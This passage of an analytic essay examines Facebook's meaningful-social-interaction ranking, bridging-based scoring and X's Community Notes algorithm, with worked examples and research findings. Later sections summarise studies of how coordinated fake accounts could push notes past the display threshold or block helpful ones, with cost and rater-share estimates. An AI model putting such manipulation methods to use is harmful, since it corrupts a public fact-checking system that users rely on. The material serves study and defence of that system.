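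Some of the internal memos are also stronger evidence than others. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* points out that any employee could post on Facebook's internal network, and that many of those quoted had no part in the decisions they discussed. A data science team's survey or experiment deserves more trust than a colleague's comment on it.

### The fixes that Facebook considered

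In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of deep reshares, meaning posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. In July a proposal to cut the value of several emoji reactions began to circulate. Facebook shelved it at the last minute, partly because it would have valued some emotions more than others. Some employees had argued that anger is a core human emotion, or that protest movements against corrupt governments need it.

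Facebook removed downstream MSI from the ranking of political and health posts in spring 2020, after tests showed that doing so reduced the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other posts. According to her notes, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI. Facebook was judging the change by the metric it was supposed to correct, so an improvement such as fewer angry arguments would have counted as a loss.

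According to an undated internal Facebook document, limiting the fix to political and health posts was not enough because the classifier missed many political posts in countries at high risk of violence. Facebook staff therefore planned to test removing the downstream-share signal from all posts.

Facebook also tried a signal closer to the bridging goal, ranking comments by positive engagement from diverse audiences. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the comments that did well were "much less likely" to be reported for bullying, hate or inciting violence. Fewer reports suggest that the comments were of higher quality, but they don't indicate trust.

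*Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* (Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues) lists a launch note titled "Civic Ranking: Engagement-Based Worth Your Time". Gizmodo, which published the documents, describes it as an experiment meant to rank political posts higher if they were worth the user's time. The note's title suggests that the ranker used engagement to infer which posts were worth it. If so, the experiment kept part of MSI's weakness, because a post can hold people's attention even if they aren't glad of it later.

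Merrill and Oremus describe another set of experiments that came closer to testing whether Facebook brought people together. Facebook showed some users more often to randomly chosen friends, then stopped and checked whether the pairs kept talking. Contact that continues after the extra exposure ends is better evidence of a closer friendship than a comment made during it. But the experiments measured ties between existing friends, and political opponents are usually not friends.

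In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise political posts in the feed, as Cunningham and colleagues note. *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, a January 2025 announcement by Joel Kaplan of Meta, Facebook's parent company, partly reversed this policy of limiting political content. Users would get more control over how much politics they saw, and Facebook would again treat political posts from accounts they followed more like other posts. It would rank these posts using signals such as likes and views, which do not depend on approval from both sides.

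### What remains unknown about the effect on society

Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and said some partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. The company also told Fox Business that meaningful engagement with friends and family was better for well-being than the alternative. It could also point to the fall in time spent on Facebook, a drawback it had accepted in advance.

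The fall in time spent counts against the idea that Facebook only wanted people to stay longer, though the company gained comments and daily users in return. If polarization was already rising before MSI, then MSI cannot have started it, but it could still have made it worse.

The documents don't establish how much the ranking affected society. Facebook's experiments support causal claims about feeds, for instance that removing downstream MSI reduced the spread of false content. Estimating an effect on society would require comparing places or periods that differed in the ranking but little else. Hagey and Horwitz cite a figure from Spain that shows the difficulty. Insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics and society rose by 43% over 15 months, but the period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the new ranking existed.

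Facebook also kept changing other parts of the ranker. The changes listed in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) include a December 2017 measure against posts that beg for likes and comments, a January 2018 preference for trusted news sources, and a March 2018 preference for local news outside the United States. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) concludes that determining the role of the weights would require more detailed data.

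### What outside researchers found

The most direct check on the parties' complaints would be to count negative posts before and after January 2018, using the same method on more than one platform. Baranowski, Kruschinski and colleagues, in *Patterns of Negative Campaigning during the 2019 European Election*, provide a careful count for the period after the change. They coded 8,153 Facebook posts by parties in twelve countries in the month before the vote. Only 17% were negative, meaning they attacked a political opponent, while 26% were positive, 49% neutral and 8% mixed. Users shared negative posts more often than positive or neutral ones.

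So the incentive parties described did exist in 2019, but most parties did not follow it nearly as far as the Polish team said it had. Baranowski and colleagues add that earlier studies of campaigns on Twitter, which did not use MSI, found that 15% to 18% of posts were negative. Without an earlier count on Facebook, their figures cannot show whether MSI raised the share. Opposition parties attacked in about 20% of their posts and governing parties in about 10%, so a change of government could shift a country's figure without any change in the ranker.

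Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, followed the pages of more than a thousand local parties in the United States from before the change to after it. Towards the end of 2018, Republican pages began to receive far more comments, shares and reactions than Democratic ones. According to Miami University's *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility* (2022), users shared the Republican posts 1.68 million times in the first half of 2019, about twice as often as the Democratic posts, although the Democrats posted more.

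Meta called a link to MSI "implausible", according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, and said that the ranking change had reduced public content and that the trend coincided with a divisive election. Reuning and colleagues found no such jump on Twitter, which weakens the election explanation. But the jump on Facebook came months after Facebook launched MSI, and they say only that a link to the algorithm "seems possible". Their counts also measure how people responded to posts, and a party can gain comments without becoming more provocative.

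In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) collected posts published by a sample of the pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed. They used the years before 2018 to predict what would have happened without MSI. The political share of posts was 15.5% higher than predicted in the first year after the change (like a rise from 18% to about 21%) and 22.1% higher by the fourth year. The share rose because pages and groups published fewer posts about other things, while the number of political posts barely changed.

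Zaman and colleagues suggest that the ranker filtered out non-political posts that drew little engagement. But their data contain the posts that pages published, whether or not anyone saw them. If MSI caused the change, it probably did so by giving pages less reason to post about recipes or sport. Creators would then have adapted to the ranker, though in a way that nobody complained about to Facebook. The comparison still relies on a prediction, and anything else that changed American pages after January 2018 would look like an effect of MSI.

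Negativity does not always increase engagement with news organisations' posts. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) found what its title states across six countries. For non-political news, negativity had no relation to engagement, so a publisher covering sport or celebrities would gain no engagement by becoming more negative, however heavily comments were weighted.

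### A creator with ten hours

A small model of adversarial Goodhart explains why a creator who dislikes provocation might still produce it. Suppose someone running a party's page has 10 hours a week to divide between provocative posts and substantial ones. An hour of provocation earns three comments and an hour of substance earns one. If p hours go to provocation, the total is

C = 3p + (10 − p) = 10 + 2p

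Each hour moved from substance to provocation adds two comments, so the creator who wants the most comments spends all ten hours on provocation and gets 30. An even split would get 20, and substance alone 10. The creator would make the same choice with any advantage, even if provocation got only 1.1 comments an hour and substance got 1.

Real audiences get tired of repetition, so suppose instead that each kind of post earns comments in proportion to the square root of the hours spent on it: C = 3√p + √(10 − p). The page then gets the most comments by spending nine hours on provocation and one on substance. The ratio of hours equals the square of the ratio between the two rates, so if provocation went from earning the same as substance to earning twice as much, the page would move from an even split to 80% provocation. A moderate change in rewards could therefore produce a shift like the one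 the Polish party reported.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of problem in 1991. In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Strong rewards for the tasks that are easy to measure draw effort away from the others, so the employer may do better with weak rewards or a fixed wage. For example, teachers paid by test scores may neglect their students' curiosity. Similarly, the platform can count comments but has no measure of what readers have understood.

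A creator's own preferences can counteract the incentive to provoke. If each comment is worth m to the creator, in money or votes, and an hour spent on substance brings extra satisfaction worth v, then in the version of the model where audiences don't tire, provocation wins only if 3m > m + v, or 2m > v. That may never be true for a local history society, but it probably is for a party two weeks before an election. Such preferences may be one reason so many party posts in 2019 were still neutral or positive.

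Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2019) generalise the problem in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* People divide their effort among activities, each activity raises some measurable features, and an evaluator chooses how to score the features. A student, for example, can raise a homework mark by studying or by copying. Whether the evaluator can get the student to study depends on whether another activity would produce the same features with less effort. If any scoring rule that rewards higher feature values can encourage the desired effort, some weighted sum of the features can too. Adding up weighted predictions, as a value model does, therefore doesn't in itself stop a platform from encouraging substance. But if provocation produces every signal that substance does, with less effort, no choice of positive weights will help. The platform has to find a signal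 that takes less effort to produce through substance than through provocation.

The simple model assumes that every hour goes to one kind of post or the other. Nicole Immorlica, Meena Jagadeesan and Brendan Lucier's *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) instead models competing creators who choose how much quality and how much clickbait to put into the same post. Users put up with clickbait only if the post is good enough, so creators who use more of it also invest more in quality, and Twitter data show the same correlation. Engagement ranking then encourages some quality, but it can still leave users worse off than random recommendations because the clickbait cancels out the benefit. Which model fits a political page depends on whether its readers would stop commenting if the posts contained nothing but attacks.

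### The same creator under a bridging score

Suppose the platform instead ranks posts by approval from both political sides rather than by comments. Provocation no longer helps the creator, because it rarely pleases opponents, but the creator can also write about harmless subjects. If an hour spent on rescued dogs brings four such approvals and an hour spent on a fair account of the abortion debate brings one, the creator in the simple model stops writing about abortion, and in the square-root version spends 94% of the time on dogs. The bridging score rises and the feed becomes more pleasant, but readers learn less about what their opponents think.

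Real data support part of this mechanism. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues applied bridging-based ranking to a dataset of 70 million links shared on Facebook. A simple version could improve the quality of the websites at the top, but it could also push down links about controversial topics. Posts on those topics would then have fewer readers, which would give creators a reason to avoid them. The analysis used links that people had already shared, so it could not show whether creators would do so.

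*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a paper from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, makes the more hopeful suggestion that journalists and politicians might change their content to do well under friendlier algorithms, which would add to the benefits. The model also allows for this if the score rewards fair treatment of a hard subject at least as much per hour as treatment of an easy one. The challenge's experiment could not test either prediction because it changed only the participants' feeds, and creators had no reason to write differently for so few readers.

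## How is cross-partisan approval scored, and what scores well without adding to understanding?

How a platform scores reactions from opposing camps affects whether a creator gains more from posts about rescued dogs than from a fair account of the abortion debate. The crudest method counts all cross-partisan engagement, so an insult counts as much as a friendly question. Such engagement is common. *Cross-Partisan Interactions on Twitter* (Çetinkaya, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) reports that 34% of direct replies in a 2020 Twitter sample went to someone from the other camp.

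### Replies from the other side

People are ruder, on average, to the other party than to their own. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026), in *F*** You Biden*, scored 2.4 million replies to posts on X from the 2024 US election campaign. They used Perspective, a Google tool that rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. These are the median scores:

| | Replies from the same party | Replies from the other party |
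|---|---|---|
| To Democratic posts | 0.156 | 0.237 |
| To Republican posts | 0.164 | 0.263 |

Scores for replies from the other party and from the same party overlap a good deal. Going by the study's effect sizes, a random reply from the other party would score higher than a random reply from the same party about 58% of the time under Democratic posts and 60% under Republican ones. The count therefore mixes a lot of ordinary disagreement with a smaller amount of abuse.

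Reddit shows a similar pattern. Rajadesingan, Budak and Resnick (2021), in *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)*, found that 29.8% of cross-party replies were toxic in political forums and 24.4% in non-political ones. Replies within a party were less toxic in both. The type of forum mattered more than party, since political replies to opponents in non-political forums were less toxic than replies to allies in political forums. *Navigating Multidimensional Ideologies with Reddit's Political Compass* (2024) found that in a Reddit forum about political ideologies, comments between left and right were 4% to 7% more toxic than random pairings would produce, while comments between people of the same ideology were 8% to 12% less toxic.

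These differences are modest, but a ranker could make them matter more. Across the 177 topics in the Twitter sample, Çetinkaya and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between the share of cross-party replies and the share of toxic content. A ranker that promoted posts for drawing replies from the other side would therefore tend to favour the more toxic topics. Some topics, such as health insurance and the NFL draft, drew many cross-party replies without much toxicity. To favour those, a platform would have to consider the tone of the replies as well as their number.

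The count also favours the party whose opponents attack it more. In the 2024 data, Republicans wrote 66% of the replies to Democratic posts, while Democrats wrote 29% of those to Republican posts. A ranker using this count would have promoted Democratic posts partly because Republicans were attacking them. The count has all these faults before anyone optimises for it, so its initial validity is poor, much like that of exposure diversity.

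### The lowest approval in any group

Counting only approval removes the insults. In its simplest form, called max-min approval, diverse approval is the lowest approval rate that an item gets in any group. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, define it as

score(s) = min a(s, G), taken over all groups G

where a(s, G) is the share of group G that approves of item s. Here are three invented posts:

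| Post | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a conservative politician | 80% | 10% | 10 |
| Fair account of a dispute over housing | 55% | 50% | 50 |
| Pet video | 90% | 92% | 90 |

Max-min approval ranks the attack last, however much the left likes it. On a platform where nine in ten users lean left, overall approval would be 73% for the attack and 54.5% for the housing post, so a plain vote would put the attack first. Max-min approval gives the smaller group as much influence as the larger one. It suited a 2024 dialogue that Konya and colleagues ran among more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, where they expected unequal numbers from each side. The dialogue produced joint statements that at least 84% of the participants on each side supported.

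Of the two political posts, the one more likely to help people understand each other scores higher. The scoring goes wrong when the pet video is included. The peacebuilders' dialogue didn't have this problem because every statement answered a question about the conflict.

Max-min approval also depends on which groups the designers count. If they count only left and right, the score doesn't reflect differences of religion, age or region. But adding a group can lower a score and never raise it, and estimates for small groups are noisy. Suppose 60% of every group approves of a post and the platform asks 25 people in each. The lowest estimate averages about 54% with two groups and about 42% with twenty.

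Konya and colleagues had a related problem. They counted many demographic groups and used a model to estimate missing votes, so one wrong estimate could exclude a statement that bridged the main divide. They therefore also accepted statements that did well under a second method, taken from Community Notes.

### The formula behind Community Notes

When Community Notes started in 2021, under the name Birdwatch, a note needed "helpful" ratings from 84% of its raters. Raters tended to support notes from their own side, so a large enough camp could get its notes approved on its own. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that the platform switched in February 2022 to a method based on agreement among people who usually disagree.

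The method does not ask raters about their politics. It fits a model, known as matrix factorisation, to everyone's past ratings, where "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The global mean, μ, is the same for every rating. The rater's leniency, iᵤ, is high for people who call most notes helpful. The rater's viewpoint (fᵤ) and the note's viewpoint (fₙ) are single numbers on a common scale, and people who rate the same notes alike get similar viewpoints. In practice, the scale runs roughly from the political left to the right. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their viewpoints is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The note's intercept, iₙ, is the support that viewpoints and leniency do not explain. X shows a note if its intercept reaches 0.40 and it passes further checks.

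Suppose the global mean is 0.5, every rater has a leniency of zero, and four raters have viewpoints of −1, −1, +1 and +1.

| Ratings | Note intercept | Note viewpoint | Clears 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | −0.5 | No |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

For the first note, the model predicts 0.5 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for the raters at −1, and 0.5 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for the raters at +1. The raters' viewpoints fully explain these ratings, so the note's intercept is 0. All four raters liked the second note regardless of viewpoint, so its intercept must be 0.5.

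Extra supporters on one side do not help a note's score. If eleven raters at +1 call a note helpful and two at −1 call it unhelpful, its intercept is about zero, even though it has 85% approval and would have passed the old rule.

The example leaves out shrinkage, a penalty in the fitting procedure that pulls every intercept and viewpoint towards zero unless the ratings provide enough evidence to move it. The penalty is five times as heavy on intercepts as on viewpoints (0.15 against 0.03 in the version that *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) matched to X's code). This matters most when only one camp has rated a note. If every rater so far is at +1 and approves, the note may be excellent or merely partisan. With the raters' viewpoints held fixed, the model gives the note an intercept of about 0.08 and a viewpoint of about 0.41, and a thousand more approving ratings from the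 same camp would hardly change either number. The intercept of the note that all four raters liked drops only from 0.50 to 0.48.

*Community Notes by X*, a forum post explaining the algorithm, quotes the designers as saying they made the penalty heavier because they would rather miss good notes than show bad ones.

### How few notes pass

By late January 2025, contributors had written 1.85 million notes. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 7.9% of them had the status "helpful", 4.0% "not helpful", and 88.1% "needs more ratings". About 60% of individual ratings were "helpful", so raters were not especially hard to please. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), since updated with data up to June 2026, puts the helpful share at 9.4% and the share needing more ratings at 87.1%. The two studies may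 not count the same set of notes, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that a larger share of notes now passes. The second study finds that the helpful share has broadly fallen since May 2024.

The status "Needs more ratings" covers both notes that divide the camps and notes that few people have rated. Andreou and Sirivianos could partly separate these by comparing languages. Among notes with at least five ratings, X showed 7.8% of Greek notes and 10.9% of all notes. But a typical Greek note had only 19 ratings, against 37 overall, and the gap in the share shown disappeared when they compared notes with similar numbers of ratings. Some of the notes that never appear therefore have too few raters, whatever the two camps might have thought of them.

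### Approval without bridging

Among notes that do have enough ratings, the subject makes a large difference. Andreou and Sirivianos sorted notes by keyword and found these shares on display in June 2026:

| Subject | Share of notes shown |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| AI and technology | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| COVID-19 and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
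| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

In their data, notes on scams outnumber notes on immigration by about three to one. Among the notes that X shows, the ratio is about twelve to one. People of any party may find the scam notes useful, but requiring approval from both sides has changed the mix of subjects without anyone deciding that immigration matters less. In a feed, which isn't limited to corrections, posts about pets and sunsets can gain share in the same way.

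Vague wording can have the same effect within politics. Almost anyone can approve of "politicians should listen to ordinary people", because readers on each side have their own idea of which politicians are not listening. Community Notes seems fairly resistant to this. In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues recall that people across the political spectrum liked specific notes in early tests. The interviewer had noticed that divisive notes were often general, such as one saying the 2020 election was fair. One of the designers said opponents can agree on a note saying that a video shows a bombing from two years ago, not the current conflict. But people rating notes have to judge whether a note helps with a particular post. People who like a slogan in their feed don't have to make that judgment, so vague posts may do better there.

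Prejudiced posts can score well too. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of each party. If no member of the minority likes a joke at its expense but 75% of everyone else does, the joke has 71% approval in each party. That gives it a max-min score of 71, well above the housing post's 50. The designers could count the minority as a third group, which would cut the score to zero. But then any group they count can lower the score of a post that everyone else values, for good reasons or bad ones. Ovadya and Thorburn accept that a platform may need separate rules about which bridges to encourage.

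A post can also win approval across the divide that a score measures while people remain split along another. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the Community Notes model to 213 million ratings and gave each rater and note a second viewpoint, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news. In a separate test, the second viewpoint improved predictions of held-back ratings, while a third added almost nothing. Two conservatives who disagree about whether to trust a health agency may have the same viewpoint on X's single scale. If both approve of a note about vaccines, they have bridged a real disagreement that the model does not record.

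X's single scale also lets through some notes, but not many, that please left and right but divide people by their trust in institutions. Among the notes with at least 100 ratings that divided left and right least, Andreou and Sirivianos found that X showed 71.5% of those that also divided raters least on the second scale, and 11.7% of those that divided them most. The divisive notes tended to have low intercepts, because many raters in both political camps disliked them. Max-min approval gives weaker protection. If half of each party approves of a post about vaccines, it scores 50% and ties with the housing post.

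Raters on both sides can also approve a false claim. Neither score uses information about whether a claim is true, so a false claim that all four raters accept gets the same intercept of 0.5 as a true one. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) compared raters' verdicts on health notes with those of an automated checking system. The system disagreed with the raters about the relevance of 11.7% of the notes they had found helpful, and about the correctness of 14.0%. For notes that raters had found unhelpful, the disagreement was only 5.5%. Some of the helpful notes cited sources that had little to do with their claims. The researchers suspect that raters reward fluent writing.

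### What a good score leaves out

Even if the note with ratings of 1, 1, 0 and 0 is true, it gets the same zero intercept as a partisan jab with the same ratings, and X does not show it. This seems to happen more often on divisive subjects. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites research by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti that found that accurate notes were less likely to get "helpful" status when the content was more polarising, for example around national elections.

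Baxter and colleagues answer that the aim is to inform people, and that there may be little point in showing a correct note that will not inform them. If readers find a note unfair, they may also trust other notes less. This argument is reasonable for readers who would reject the note, but it leaves out readers with no firm opinion yet. Hiding the note may mislead them. Andreou and Sirivianos mention a 2020 study by Pennycook and colleagues in which warnings on some false headlines made headlines without warnings look more accurate.

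In the interview, Coleman said that most of the notes people see deal with controversial political subjects. Keyword data from 2026 suggest a more mixed picture, with X showing roughly 21,900 notes on scams, more than on elections, Israel and Gaza, and immigration combined (about 17,600). The counts are not conclusive, because the keywords identified a subject for only a fifth of the notes and the data don't include how many people saw each note.

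Minority grievances have a further disadvantage. Suppose members of an ethnic minority post about being stopped by the police, and the posts get 60% approval on the left and 25% on the right. The score is 25, half that of the housing post, even if nearly everyone in the minority thinks the posts are accurate. Readers who have never had the experience might learn something from the posts, but some will withhold approval because the posts make them uncomfortable. Ovadya and Thorburn mention the argument that even destructive conflict can drive social change. A campaign against discrimination may have to annoy people for years before most of them agree with it.

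The rules for raters may add to this disadvantage. On X, new contributors can write notes only after their ratings have matched the eventual verdicts, and the algorithm discards the ratings of people who differ too much from the consensus. *Community Notes by X* objects that contributors have to give their own opinion and predict everyone else's with the same click. Alimohammadi and colleagues, whose work Andreou and Sirivianos summarise, argue that moderation by consensus pushes minority raters towards the majority view. They would weight raters by proven reliability instead of agreement.

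### Approval as a sign of quality

Despite these faults, approval from opposing camps seems to go with quality. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which medical professionals checked 205 notes about COVID-19 and found 97% of them accurate. *Beyond the Crowd*, which used a different method, reported a less favourable result. A high accuracy rate does not by itself show that the formula improves accuracy, because the notes that X leaves out might be nearly as accurate.

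Raters seem to respond to evidence and not only to whether a note suits their politics. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) found that 7% of helpful notes in English linked to professional fact-checkers, compared with 1% of notes that raters had judged unhelpful. Solovev and Pröllochs, in a study that Andreou and Sirivianos cite, found that raters were less likely to call a note helpful if it linked to a heavily biased source, whichever side the source favoured.

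Bertani and colleagues compared the current formula with the old 84% rule by having ten evaluators read 160 notes, half from the months before the change and half from the months after. The later notes had a higher average score (28.8 against 15.5), but with so few notes the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.155). A smaller share of notes received a verdict under the current formula.

Baxter says the formula should favour accurate notes because people who have disagreed about many earlier notes tend to agree that a note is helpful only if it is also very accurate. Baxter adds that the method almost works better on polarising subjects, because people will approve of a note on a subject that divides nobody even if its writing or source is a little weaker.

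This explains both the accuracy of the notes and the success of the pet video. Agreement between opponents is good evidence about an item only if they had reason to disagree about it. Left and right had reasons to disagree about housing, so 50% approval on each side suggests that the writer treated both fairly. The 90% approval of the pet video shows only that people like pets, because neither side had a reason to disagree about them. Even on contested subjects, the inference holds only if raters are honest, since coordinated accounts can imitate agreement. AI writers can also aim for it.

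Accuracy is also a different goal from mutual understanding. The designers say they want to add helpful context, so by their standard a note that corrects a false claim about a politician succeeds even if readers still despise everyone who voted for that politician. Twitter's own survey, which Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite, found that seeing a helpful note made people about 26% less likely to agree with the post it corrected. The survey did not measure how they felt about the people who share the post.

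The closest evidence on relations between opponents concerns the contributors themselves. Bertani and colleagues mapped who rated whose notes well or badly, before and after the new formula. The division between contributors fell from 0.74 to 0.65, on a scale where 1 means a perfect split into two hostile camps, but the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. That rise may have come from new contributors trying to earn the right to write notes, since they can reject a bad note by spotting an obvious flaw but have to check a good note's sources before approving it. The study had no control group, so other changes at X during those months may also have contributed.

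### Narrowing what the score compares

Ovadya and Thorburn, who advocate bridging, call diverse approval a promising signal with downsides that designers need to reduce, and they recommend adding other signals to it. Like bridging itself, diverse approval does not require agreement. A conservative who opposes rent control can still approve of a progressive's account of it because the account is fair.

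The most direct remedy for the pet video is to apply the score only to civic posts, meaning posts about politics and public affairs. The feed then ranks the pet video by other criteria, and the housing post beats the attack by 50 to 10. This remedy depends on a classifier that can recognise civic posts, and Facebook's classifier missed many political posts in countries at high risk of violence. The remedy also doesn't exclude easy political subjects, such as a candidate's tribute to local firefighters or a promise to cut waste.

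A platform could also compare each post's score with the usual score for its subject. If pet videos usually score 88 and posts about housing usually score 20, a pet video that scores 90 is 2 points above the usual score and a housing post that scores 50 is 30 points above. The housing post would rank first, and creators would no longer gain much by switching from housing to pets. This adjustment does not help with shared prejudice or errors that both sides accept, because those posts may well score highly for their subject. It could even favour them if most other posts on the subject divide people. It also cannot show whether readers who approve of a fair post come to trust their opponents more. That takes an experiment on real feeds, like the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's test of predicted approval from both parties.

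## Can raters or AI writers raise a cross-partisan approval score artificially?

Approval from both sides is informative only if the people who approve usually disagree. Community Notes can only infer raters' viewpoints from how they rated earlier notes, and people can choose those ratings strategically. One person with several accounts could rate notes so that some accounts look left-wing and others right-wing. If all the accounts then approve of the same note, the algorithm counts their support as agreement between opponents. Any feed ranker that inferred users' politics from the posts they liked would have the same weakness.

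### Why faking agreement is harder than faking votes

Each fake account adds a vote to a simple count, but extra support from one camp barely moves a Community Notes score. A manipulator therefore needs accounts that seem to disagree with each other, and has to prepare them before the target note appears. Reusing those accounts is risky because they will keep appearing together on the same notes. Any success may also be temporary, since more contributors see and rate a note once X displays it, and honest ratings can bring the score back down.

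Selvam and colleagues measured how much protection this gives, using X's public data up to January 2025, which include 126.9 million ratings. They first simulated 100 accounts that rated notes strategically, and found that the accounts could reach viewpoints from about −0.4 to 0.4. They then took real notes less than two weeks old (X locks the status of older ones) and calculated how many extra ratings would lift each note's score above 0.40, the level it needs for display. This table gives the share of notes for which fewer than ten would be enough:

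| Notes with a score below | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the "not helpful" threshold) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes below the display threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 10.7% applies to the lower half of notes and assumes that false accounts can take up any viewpoint found among real raters. The figure is 7.0% if they are limited to the range of viewpoints that the simulated accounts reached. Notes already close to the threshold are much easier to push over it, and notes that raters have clearly rejected cannot be pushed over it with so few ratings. "Lower quality" in this study means a low score, so some of these notes may be accurate but disliked by one side.

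The analysis also found that a sincere "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. With raters' viewpoints held fixed, the algorithm in effect draws a straight line through the ratings, from left to right, and bases the score on the line's height at the political centre. Suppose everyone who has rated a note so far is moderately left-wing and likes it. If someone much further to the left then rates it unhelpful, the line slopes upwards to the right, as if approval grew in that direction, and its height at the centre rises. Selvam and colleagues call this property "arguably undesirable".

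### The safeguards at X

Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note would cost about $30, nearly all of it for keeping ten phone-verified accounts for a month. X could make accounts more expensive by requiring stricter identity checks, but that would also turn away honest contributors.

X has instead made it harder for accounts to choose their target. Contributors can rate any note they come across, but X also asks some of them to rate particular notes. The new safeguard calculates a second score from these requested ratings alone. If this score differs too much from the overall score, X does not show the note. A manipulator cannot easily arrange to be asked. If X asked 1% of contributors, the manipulator would need about 100 times as many accounts.

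X already had other safeguards. It looks for accounts that rate in suspiciously similar ways, and it recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. Both safeguards work better when someone reuses the same accounts. X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale, but this does little against faked agreement, which deliberately uses accounts on both sides.

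Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and the lead author was an intern there, as they disclose. One benefit of this connection is that X put the new safeguard into use before they published the weakness, but it also gives them an interest in showing that the problem is under control. The hundredfold increase comes from their cost model, not from a trial against real manipulators. Their percentages describe the core formula without the other safeguards, so they probably overstate how easily someone could manipulate X today.

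### Keeping helpful notes from appearing

Raters can also act together to keep a note off the platform. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. Nobody knows the true helpfulness of a real note, so they invented 20,000 notes and assigned each a true helpfulness and a political slant. They simulated 10,750 raters, matched the number of ratings per note and per rater to real data, and ran X's open-source algorithm on the resulting 1.84 million ratings.

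Even when all the raters were honest, the algorithm held back more than 40% of the helpful notes across the conditions tested, though the paper's discussion puts the most favourable case at 30% to 40%. The share exceeded 80% when raters differed widely in leniency. In a smaller test, 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, and the algorithm held back only 1.3% of the helpful ones. Much of the loss is therefore probably due to too few ratings, although the notes in the smaller test also varied less in helpfulness. The score had poor validity even before any manipulation, because it does not measure helpfulness well with so few ratings.

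Truong and colleagues then added raters who deliberately voted against notes they thought helpful. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, even without coordinating, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. Raters who targeted only notes with a particular slant had to make up about 20% of all raters to block every such note, and notes with the opposite slant still appeared. A smaller group was enough when honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate by slant. Across these conditions, it took between 5% and 19% of raters to block 90% of the targeted notes.

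The system fails abruptly because it filters out ratings from people who agree with the final verdicts less than two-thirds of the time. When there are few bad raters, they usually disagree with the verdicts, so the filter removes them. Once there are enough of them to change the verdicts, they agree with the verdicts and pass the filter.

The two studies differ widely on how much effort manipulation takes because the attacks are different. The simulation scatters bad raters at random across thousands of notes, and they have to affect a whole category of them. X's data contained 1.15 million raters in June 2025, so 5% would be about 58,000 people. Selvam and colleagues needed fewer than ten ratings, all on one note. A group that chose its targets could probably manage with far fewer than 58,000 people.

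Selvam and colleagues used real ratings, so they could not tell whether a promoted note deserved to appear. Truong and colleagues could tell because they decided which notes deserved to appear in their simulation, but their simulated raters follow the same assumptions as the algorithm, including a single political scale. They tested the filter on raters but not X's full set of safeguards, such as the check against requested ratings. Neither study shows that anyone has manipulated live notes in these ways. Outsiders cannot run such tests on Facebook and TikTok, which use the same core algorithm, because neither Meta nor TikTok gives access to its data or code.

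### Training a writer to win approval

A writer can also raise the score without fake ratings by learning what honest raters approve of. A human writer learns this slowly, from how a few dozen notes were rated, but developers can train a language model on all the public ratings. X has let AI accounts propose notes since September 2025, although only people may rate them.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) describes how such training could work and calls it reinforcement learning from community feedback. A language model drafts notes for a post. A second model, trained on past ratings, predicts how different kinds of raters would judge each draft. The system uses these predictions to estimate the score the Community Notes formula would give, and uses that estimate as the reward. Training then makes the first model more likely to write drafts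 with high rewards. If the post contains a video of a politician, a draft that calls the politician a liar might please opponents but annoy supporters, and so get a low reward, while a draft that gives the video's date and links to the full recording could please both.

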